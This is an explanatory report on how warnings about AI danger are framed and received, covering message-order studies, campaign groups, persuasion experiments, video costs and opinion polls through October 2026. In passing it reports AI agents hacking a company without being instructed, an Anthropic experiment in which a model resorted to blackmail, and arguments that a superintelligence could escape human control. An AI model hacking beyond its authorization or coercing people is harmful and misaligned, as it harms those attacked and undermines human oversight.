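> Within a few years, AI agents could attack hospitals and power grids, and nobody may be able to stop them. This summer, OpenAI's agents hacked another company without being told to. AI is already hurting people, and some parents blame chatbots for their children's suicides. Companies should have to let outsiders test their systems before release.

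The same warning in the Engagious order would be:

> AI is already hurting people, and some parents blame chatbots for their child's suicide. This summer, OpenAI's agents hacked another company without being told to. Within a few years, AI agents could attack hospitals and power grids, and nobody may be able to stop them. Companies should have to let outsiders test their systems before release.

| Sentence | What the listener must accept when the future comes first | What the listener must accept when the present comes first |
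|---|---|---|
| Attacks on hospitals and power grids | That AI can act without orders, will soon be much more capable and will defeat its defenders, all before hearing any example | That agents like those in the example will become more capable, keep misbehaving and defeat their defenders |
| The attack by OpenAI's agents | That it happened, and that it supports a forecast the listener may already have rejected | That it happened |
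| Harm to children | That it happened, though it may now seem like a change of subject | That chatbots can do serious harm |
| Outside tests | That tests would reduce the danger | That tests would reduce the danger, or at least the harm already described |

Both versions make the same claims, so a listener who considers all of them should reach the same conclusion. Order matters if people stop listening at the first claim they reject. Suppose that 90% of listeners accept the sentence about children, 80% the one about OpenAI's agents and 50% the forecast, and that these chances are independent. Half the audience stops listening without accepting anything if the forecast comes first, compared with a tenth if the sentence about children does. In both cases 36% accept all three claims, because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 is the same in any order.

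The Engagious script also depends on the incident making the forecast easier to believe. If it raised acceptance of the forecast from 50% to 65% among people who had already heard and accepted the example, 47% would accept all three claims. All the percentages here are invented. The August groups suggest that the incident has some effect of this kind, but they don't show how large it is.

Starting with present harm, however, earns the listener's trust without supporting the forecast of future danger. A chatbot that harms a lonely teenager fails in a different way from a group of agents that hacks a company, and the first is poor evidence that the second will get worse. A listener who notices this may feel tricked, which is one reason some people who worry about extinction would rather state it plainly at the start.

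The order also changes the message. Speakers who give a forward-looking warning say that present AI is not very dangerous, while those who use this script start with the damage AI is already doing. A speaker can truthfully say both, for instance by explaining that today's harms are serious for the people who suffer them but far smaller than those that may come. Neither study tested a version that included this explanation.

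## Longer arguments in talks, readings and videos

Some campaigners believe that AI could kill everyone, perhaps within a few years. They think people who believe this should simply say it, and that looking for a gentler way to introduce the subject is a mistake.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and ControlAI, a campaign group in Britain, hold this view most firmly. In 2025, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what a system will pursue. In their view, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would probably pursue something people don't want and use up resources people need to live, and it would be too capable for anyone to stop.

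### Reasons for naming extinction

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. Legislators usually bargain, and MIRI (2024) fears that bargaining would turn any law meant to prevent extinction into an ineffective compromise. So it thinks legislators will pass a strong enough law only if they understand that AI threatens to kill everyone, including their own children. A legislator who worries only about deepfakes has no reason to insist on a law that covers anything else.

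ControlAI similarly argues that a ban on superintelligence would mean giving up economic and military advantages, so governments would always be tempted by half-measures. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that only a specific belief in the risk of extinction can outweigh that temptation, and that a vague dislike of AI can even do harm. They say the environmental movement, for example, took on so many causes that it ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped with climate change. ControlAI ran a campaign against deepfakes in its first year, but now counts any staff time spent promoting concern about job loss as a failure.

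Both groups also worry about trust. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares says that when people campaign on an issue they privately consider secondary, their arguments tend to look "off". Listeners conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something, and stop trusting them. He also doubts there is time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence.

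The argument from honesty depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and expects heavy job losses can honestly spend most of an interview on jobs. The argument about weak remedies applies mainly to people who want a ban, because a speaker who wants outside testing, as Amodei does, could win the vote of a legislator who cares only about hackers.

But for someone who does want a ban, the argument about remedies is strong. MIRI accepts that blunt speakers may lose invitations in the short term. Extinction ranked low in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but that would not refute MIRI's strategy either, because MIRI thinks no other message can produce the law it wants.

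### The campaigners' own evidence

Much of Soares's evidence comes from private meetings. At one dinner, other guests who worried about AI would say only that it might help terrorists or hostile states. An elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity, and that this could begin within three years. Outsiders can't tell how typical this official is. Soares acknowledges that some people suspect such officials of saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

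He has better records of how people responded to requests to endorse the book. According to MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. People who praised the book also did not necessarily agree with it. The retired general who gave the qualified statement said he was sceptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction.

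Soares had also advised the drafters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it should have been milder. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation that protects large companies, because it asked for annual reports, which he thought nobody who expected everyone to die would do. He admits that the veto fits both explanations. His friend was later surprised by the endorsements, but still pointed out that a bold approach that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

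People disagree even about which approach campaigners have been using. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that much public communication about AI safety has centred on catastrophe, and that the political response has been slow and has in places gone backwards. MIRI thinks most organisations have given the public a watered-down message. Each side blames the slow progress on the other's approach, but neither has counted how many messages took each approach.

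Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was probably the most widely seen plain warning so far. Fortune (2026) reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Cruz had earlier said that regulation would put the US behind China. His reaction is encouraging for people who favour plain speech, but Coxon was an insider whose colleagues backed him, and he spoke soon after AI agents had attacked a real company. His insider status, his colleagues' support or the timing could have mattered more than his wording.

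### Ten arguments and a control

In 2024 AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, tested arguments for existential risk on the American public. It polled about 570 people in four rounds, about 500 of them in the largest. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. The eleven included a control argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

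In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The ten real arguments raised it by about 1.3 percentage points on average, a small effect for which the evidence is weak. With 500 people, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If these people had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least this wide would appear about 7% of the time.

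Counterarguments seem to have mattered more. When the researchers listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But the researchers compared rounds of the poll instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, so something else may have differed between rounds.

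The results for particular arguments are less certain, because each had only about 45 readers in the largest round. The most effective arguments were about human activity getting out of control, through people with bad aims, catastrophic tools or change that is too fast. Arguments that AI would be like a rival species came next. This ranking fits the message test, where messages about weapons of mass destruction scored better than messages about extinction.

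The argument from expert opinion did worst. Readers seem to have learned from it that experts put the risk at around 5%, and many had started with a higher estimate (the average was 24% and the median was 11%). A speaker who quotes 5% to alarm an audience may therefore reassure it. Quoting one expert with a much higher estimate might have the opposite effect, but the poll did not test this.

Readers' ratings of how compelling an argument was were a poor guide to how it shifted their estimates. The music argument was rated third most compelling of the eleven but was third worst at raising estimates. Some readers may have found it convincing about music but not about AI risk. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

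### The Harvard event

Soares made a much longer case at the Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Attendees estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded, choosing from seven bands. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after. Their median estimate rose one band, from a midpoint of 50% to one of 70%. Kestin and Soares broke down the changes by how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

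| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The newcomers in the first row moved most, but 60% of 15 is only nine people, and we would expect a mean rise of 12 points if each of those nine moved up by one 20-point band. The newcomers had not started with lower estimates than the others, so they weren't simply catching up. They also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

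None of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down, though two people are too few to establish a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the objections, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will understand human values better. The experts may also have heard Soares's case before and had little reason to change their minds.

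The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who found the argument striking may have realised how little they had known and rated their earlier knowledge lower. This could explain part of the pattern in the table.

There was no control group, the attendees had chosen to come, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left early, unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their estimates, the share who raised theirs would fall from 33% to 22%.

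Even after hearing objections, far more people moved up than down, whereas people who saw counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll mostly moved down. One possible reason is that Soares could answer each objection, while the poll's readers saw the counterarguments last and without a reply. If so, a campaigner might do better in a discussion than in a leaflet that lists both sides. But the two audiences were also very different. Nobody has reported asking the Harvard attendees again months later.

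### A short reading for AI experts

A 2025 survey randomly assigned AI experts to different readings, which gives it a better design than the Harvard study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 111 experts took part, about 10% of the 1,090 who received an email. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", on a five-point scale. After reading one of four passages, they rated the statements again:

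- Stuart Russell's summary of fears about misaligned AI
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies
- *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes rapid progress in the near future
- a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the control

Experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The different passages had similar effects, though Russell's seemed the most plausible to its readers. The survey's author suggests that experts hold stable worldviews, seeing AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't, and that a short reading rarely changes these.

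That may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If answers varied by about 1.2 points and each expert's two answers had a correlation of 0.8, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 points between two passages. The main experiments on the public found shifts about half that size, so the reading could have had a similar effect undetected.

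The experts' written objections may be more useful to speakers. One complained of readings that "extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints", and another saw drama but no evidence. Amodei's 2023 forecast also extrapolated from trends in computing. A speaker addressing technical people may therefore need to show that a trend exists and explain why it should continue.

### Sponsored videos

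Few people will attend a lecture about AI, so campaigners have turned to online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. A video that ControlAI paid another creator to make received 1.6 million, and an episode of *SciShow* that it sponsored received 1.8 million. ControlAI (2026) counts 14 such collaborations in its 2025 results, with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers combined. That total doesn't measure how many people watched the videos, and it counts many people more than once because they subscribe to several of these channels.

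Other groups pay for such work. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output during that time was about AI's effects on society. These videos compete with a much larger supply of material about AI. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos, found that most of the popular conversation was about immediate and personal matters.

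A sponsor can't choose what the creator believes. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* deal, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other view seriously. That may make him more credible to doubters, but it is quite different from the plain warning that ControlAI recommends.

Exciting titles also get more views on YouTube. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI danger, said his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Viewers who click on "murder" and find a staged test may feel misled and lose trust, which is the danger Soares warns about.

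### What views cost

80,000 Hours (2025), a non-profit that gives career advice, published unusually detailed figures for its first two long videos. One retells *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses people. The other is about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025.

| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
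| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | About $0.40 |

The organisation had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. At these costs, a dollar bought about 525 minutes of viewing on the first video and 144 on the second. Abramovitch estimates in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that a dollar of YouTube advertising buys about eight minutes, so a successful video is far cheaper per minute watched. But both of these videos were successes, and a funder also has to pay for videos that few people watch.

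Abramovitch also tried to account for quality by multiplying viewing time by scores for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how far the funder agrees with that message. Good channels scored 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. The scores are subjective, and some of the data were wrong. One creator replied that correcting his costs and viewing figures raised his result from 18 to 389. He also pointed out that some podcasts buy views through advertising, which can leave a podcast with 20,000 views and only 50 likes.

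ControlAI proposes to advertise on a larger scale. At a typical price of $9 per thousand showings, $16 million would pay for about 1.8 billion showings. Miotti and colleagues use a marketing rule of thumb that people need to see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it, which would cost about 6 to 9 cents per person for each message. They expect further showings to keep helping, perhaps even after hundreds, but say no academic research supports this.

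### Why views do not measure changed beliefs

A person can remember a message without believing it. A view count doesn't show who watched. Some viewers of a film about AI catastrophe were already worried, some disliked it, and some played it without paying attention. The average viewer of the *AI 2027* video saw less than a third of it and may have missed the main argument. Likes don't reliably measure persuasion either, because people who were already convinced are probably more likely to like a video.

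Suppose the 8.9 million views of that video came from 5 million people. If it persuaded 1% of them that AI is an urgent danger, the cost was about $3 for each of the 50,000 people persuaded. If it persuaded one in 10,000, the cost was $320 for each of 500 people. The number of viewers and both rates are invented, but the view count would be the same in either case. 80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who watches or whether watching changes behaviour, and guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a three-hundredth and a third as much as an hour reading its website.

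Counting actions is somewhat better. ControlAI reports that more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers in the US and UK. About 2% of its email subscribers act when it asks them to, so an email to its 180,000 subscribers would lead about 3,600 people to act. But many of the people who acted may have worried about AI before they saw a ControlAI video.

A campaign that buys advertising could measure its effect by showing the advertisements in a randomly chosen half of a set of cities and surveying people in all of the cities before and several months after. The survey should ask everyone the same questions, whether or not they remember the advertisements, because people who remember them may have been more interested in AI from the start.

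## Opinion polls before and after September 2026

Nobody ran an experiment of that kind on the warnings of September 2026, which reached the whole country within days. The next best evidence on whether the warnings changed minds is polls that asked the same question before and after. Such polls are rare for AI. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, points out that this is because most surveys capture opinion at a single moment.

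### Questions that pollsters repeated

One of the few repeated poll questions is whether people are concerned that AI will end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. About 27% of the adults in a May 2026 poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026) called themselves liberal, so the 19-point rise among liberals would by itself lift the national figure by about 5 points (0.27 × 19). The two readings are about three years apart, so a slow rise since 2023 would look the same as a sudden one in September.

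Quinnipiac University has a shorter series of polls, with an extra one in March 2026. In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 the figure was 55%, in a sample of 1,397 adults, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. After the September warnings it was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). With about 1,400 people in each poll, the margin of error on a change between two polls is nearly four points, so chance could explain the two-point fall but not the 11-point rise.

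On this measure, Americans had become more negative about AI before the September warnings and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the question is about daily life, while the warnings were mostly about the future. Someone could become much more afraid of what AI will do in 2027 and still find it just as useful or irritating at work.

Other pollsters found attitudes to AI worsening earlier in the year. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less favourable towards AI after two years of improving attitudes, and that young adults' views had shifted most. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that young adults' concern was still rising in a late June survey. In an early March NBC News poll described by The Washington Times (2026), 57% of registered voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought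 the opposite.

Some September results suggest a further rise in concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, and its title gives the main finding. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The September warnings described a similar danger, but without an earlier answer to the same question, nobody can tell how many people had just started to worry.

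It is harder to judge whether any September rise lasted. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October. In a May poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

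The two pollsters recruit their samples differently, so the lower October figure doesn't show that people had become less worried. It doesn't show a jump in September either. Unease about the pace of AI was common in May and still common a month after Coxon's resignation, but fear of extinction could have risen and fallen between those dates.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults a set of core questions about AI in February and March, and asked 1,320 adults the same questions in June and July, using a panel recruited by random sampling. A third round with the same questions, if there is one, would be a better test of how much opinion moved over the autumn, though it would not show why.

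### What "concerned", "likely" and "risk" measure

In October 2025, 53% of Americans told Yahoo/YouGov (2025) that AI was likely to destroy humanity. About seven months later, only 27% of registered voters thought that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Plotted on one chart, these two figures would appear to show that fear had halved while AI was becoming more capable.

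The design of the October question probably explains much of the gap. People had to call the prediction likely or unlikely, with no "not sure" option, although 17% had chosen "not sure" when asked about AI's effect on their own lives. The prediction also had no deadline. And it came last in a list of five, every one of which a majority called likely:

- 64% said AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can.
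- 63% said it would become too advanced for people to control.
- 61% said it would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence.
- 60% said it would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change.
- 53% said it would destroy humanity.

The second and third predictions are hard to reconcile, yet their shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of people must have called both likely. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since "somewhat likely" can mean only a fair chance, but they suggest that many people gave this answer to anything that sounded possible. Only 20% thought it "very likely" that AI would destroy humanity. That question set no deadline, whereas an earlier poll of 2,444 Americans by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked about extinction within 10 years and within 50.

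*Politico* instead asked 2,064 adults how large the risk was, in a poll that ran from 13 to 15 September, just after the warnings. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only 37% rated it higher than moderate.

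Headlines reported this risk rating as fear, although a person can rate a risk as moderate without being afraid of it. The website Common Dreams ran *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) used a stronger word in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

The word "concerned" is even vaguer. Quinnipiac found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some people answer based on how likely the disaster is, and others based on how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably say "very concerned" because the disaster would kill everyone.

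The same person can therefore appear on different sides in different polls. A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would probably tell Quinnipiac she was concerned, might tell *Politico* the risk was moderate, and would tell Jain's pollsters that extinction was not likely. So the public could have produced the figures of 73%, 63% and 27% without changing its views.

How a poll names the danger may affect its results. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The survey ran in February and March 2026, so the vaguer wording, the earlier date or both could explain its lower figure.

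The table lists the main US polls, with the questions shortened.

| Date | Pollster | Sample | Question in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | Americans | Concerned that AI will end humanity? | 42% of liberals, 45% of conservatives |
| 23–27 October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% likely |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 | YouGov | Americans | Concerned that a technology will end the human race? | 41% concerned |
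| March 2026 | Quinnipiac, in HotHardware | 1,397 adults | Will AI do more harm than good in daily life? | 55% more harm |
| May 2026 | *The Economist* and YouGov, in Tech Newsday | Americans | How fast is AI developing? | 71% too fast |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | *The Argument*, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | *Politico*, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults | How big is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
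| Published 18 September 2026 | CBS News | Americans | Worried that AI will act on its own to harm people? | Most are |
| September 2026 | YouGov | Americans | Concerned that AI will end humanity? | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| 18–21 September 2026 | *The Economist* and YouGov | Americans | How serious are the risks of AI? | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
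| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Adults | Will AI do more harm than good in daily life? | 53% more harm |
| Published 8 October 2026 | AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | Adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast |

Only two questions in the table, the YouGov and Quinnipiac ones discussed above, were asked in the same words by the same pollster both before and after the warnings.

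### Why the timing cannot isolate a cause

Even a clear jump in September would be hard to explain, because its possible causes came so close together. News about the attack on Hugging Face was still appearing when Coxon resigned on 8 September. Amodei's essay followed four days later, other company heads joined his call, and *Politico*'s pollsters began work the next day. Everyone they polled could have heard about all of this and about the president's dismissal of it, in the middle of an election campaign.

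To separate the effect of the resignation from that of the essay, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question on 7 September, between 9 and 11 September, and after the 12th. The pollster would have needed about 1,600 people in each poll to reliably detect a change of five percentage points between two of them. Even then, some people who read about the resignation on Tuesday might not have changed their minds until the weekend, and the pollster would have wrongly attributed that change to the essay.

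On 10 September, between the two events, YouGov asked Britons about *the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026) and whether this was a realistic prospect. A single poll from one country can't isolate the effect of the resignation without a matching poll from the week before.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings, shows that worry rose in Britain as well as in the US. American politics alone, such as dislike of President Trump's AI policy, therefore can't explain the whole rise. But Britons had read the same news as Americans, so comparing the two countries doesn't show which piece of news mattered.

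Many Britons had also feared or disliked AI for some time before the worry of September. In April 2026, 41% of 2,000 people surveyed said they were afraid of it, and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity, according to King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026).

### The partisan gap

Americans' fear of AI used to have little to do with politics. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and psychology, collected data in October 2025 on 16 worries about AI. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, and all the personal characteristics in the group's model together explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Later polls show a political gap, though its size depends on the question.

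| When | Question | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI ending humanity: concerned | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| February–March 2026 | A technology ending humanity: concerned | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| 13–15 September 2026 | AI destroying humanity: at least a moderate risk | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
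| 13–15 September 2026 | Pause AI development | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
| September 2026 | AI ending humanity: concerned | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | Risks of AI: very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

The gaps are too large to be due to chance. If *Politico* questioned about 700 voters from each side, the margin of error on its 10-point gap would be about five points. The gap is largest on the question that counts only the most serious answer, which suggests the two sides differ more in how much they worry than in whether they see any danger. Most Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk.

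The gap seems to have started to open before September, since Democrats were already nine points more concerned in the winter. But the winter question did not mention AI, and Democrats and liberals are different groups. The people who call themselves liberal in 2026 are also not exactly those who did in 2023. If some worried moderates now call themselves liberal, concern among liberals would rise without anyone becoming more worried.

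Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposed slowing AI development because of competition with China. Conservatives may have followed his lead. Their concern barely fell, from 45% to 44%, while liberals became more worried, so if Trump's dismissals had an effect, they probably kept conservatives' concern from rising rather than reducing it. Liberals may have become more worried partly because Trump was not, or because they distrust companies that his administration favours. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations because pollsters did not ask people what they had heard or from whom.

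Campaigners have reason to worry that AI could become like climate change, where many people take their view of the danger from their party. Opinion had not split that far by October. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans and Democrats shared the concern about speed, and that few people thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

### Salience and the midterm elections

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought this but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank it there. They make up about 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% put AI in their top two. These shares are rough because of rounding, but expecting AI to cause human extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether people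 treated it as a priority.

Perhaps these voters expected extinction in the distant future and were worried about this year's rent. They may also have thought that no candidate could do anything about extinction. Or "likely" may have been a casual answer, like many answers in the Yahoo/YouGov list. Each explanation calls for a different message. A speaker could tell the first group when the danger could arrive, offer the second a remedy and give the third more evidence.

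The poll ended in early June, so the issue may have become more important to voters since then. Data centres were prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. But a voter who opposes a data centre because of noise or electricity bills isn't voting about the dangers Amodei described, and a subject can be prominent in a campaign without changing many votes.

All of these polls came before election day on 3 November, so they can't show whether AI changed how people voted. As a rough estimate of the plausible effect, if AI was a top-two issue for 6% of voters and a tenth of them switched parties because of it, 0.6% of voters switched. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so the margin between them would move by at most 1.2 points, which could decide a very close race but not many others.

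The real effect may have been smaller, because voters who cared about AI had no obvious party to choose. NBC's March poll had also found that voters trusted neither party to handle it. In October, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but many of them probably disapproved of most of what he did and would have voted against his party anyway.

An exit poll could show how many voters named AI as an issue, but not how they would have voted if nobody had mentioned it. Researchers could learn more by comparing districts where candidates campaigned on AI with similar districts where they did not.

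### Why people worry, or don't

Jobs are a recurring concern in the polls. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that he could imagine self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. In March, 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A year earlier, however, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that workers generally did not expect their own jobs to disappear.

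In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. This fits the message test in which warnings about AI-designed weapons did better than warnings about extinction. Still, 33% is a large share for a concern that was until recently confined to films.

Distrust of AI companies is another source of worry. In the May CBS News/YouGov poll, 78% thought that AI companies wanted more power for themselves, and the same share thought the companies wanted to replace workers. Even so, about half of *Politico*'s respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone genuinely believe it, while 26% shared the critics' suspicion that such statements are marketing.

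The best evidence on why people are not worried is from 2023. Researchers asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and asked those who disagreed to explain why in their own words. About 31% disagreed, and some of them gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
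| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep control of AI | 9% |
| AI will bring benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The third reason matters most for a warning about future danger. Many people saw no need to act because AI was not yet dangerous. A speaker who begins by saying that present systems are fairly safe is agreeing with these listeners' premise, and so has to explain at once why waiting is a mistake. One person wrote that AI seemed more helpful than harmful for now, but that their answer would probably change if AI became more harmful. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 may have changed some people's answers, but nobody has repeated the survey to find out.

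The first reason is partly a response to the statement's wording, which put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several people objected to the comparison or said that climate change was more urgent, and younger people were more likely to name other priorities (43%, against 28% of older people). People who named other priorities might still support a law on AI. People do not always know why they hold an opinion, so they may have thought of some of these reasons afterwards.

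### Why people who fear AI go on using it

Use of AI has grown along with the worry. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use one every day. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". An employee who uses a chatbot because her manager expects it may not think AI is safe.

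People also tend to think AI is worse for the world than for themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% rated generative AI as very or extremely risky for society, 32% for the average American and 23% for themselves. In a Fox News poll described by Balara (2026), voters said by 56% to 21% that AI hurts job creation, but by only 30% to 26% that it hurts their own lives. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll, 85% of chatbot users said they found chatbots helpful.

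It is not irrational to worry about AI and keep using it. A person who stops using a chatbot loses all its convenience but barely reduces the risk of a catastrophe, just as one driver who sells his car barely affects the climate. Both might still vote for a rule that applied to everyone. A person can also fully believe a warning about future AI and still ask today's chatbot for a recipe.

According to Rutgers University, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision, without human review, on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster medical treatment. Between 45% and 54% would not use AI in those decisions at all. A rule that keeps people in charge therefore matches the views many people already hold, including many who use AI daily.

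### What the public wants done

More Americans want to slow AI down than to stop it, but the split depends on the options pollsters offer. *Politico* asked people to choose between continuing development and pausing it because AI is already "good enough", and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

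Campaigners for a pause and campaigners for pacing can each find a poll that suits them, but public support for the two positions overlaps. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported a pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. At least a third must therefore have supported both. Many people evidently want more caution but have no firm view on what form it should take, which leaves legislators a lot of freedom.

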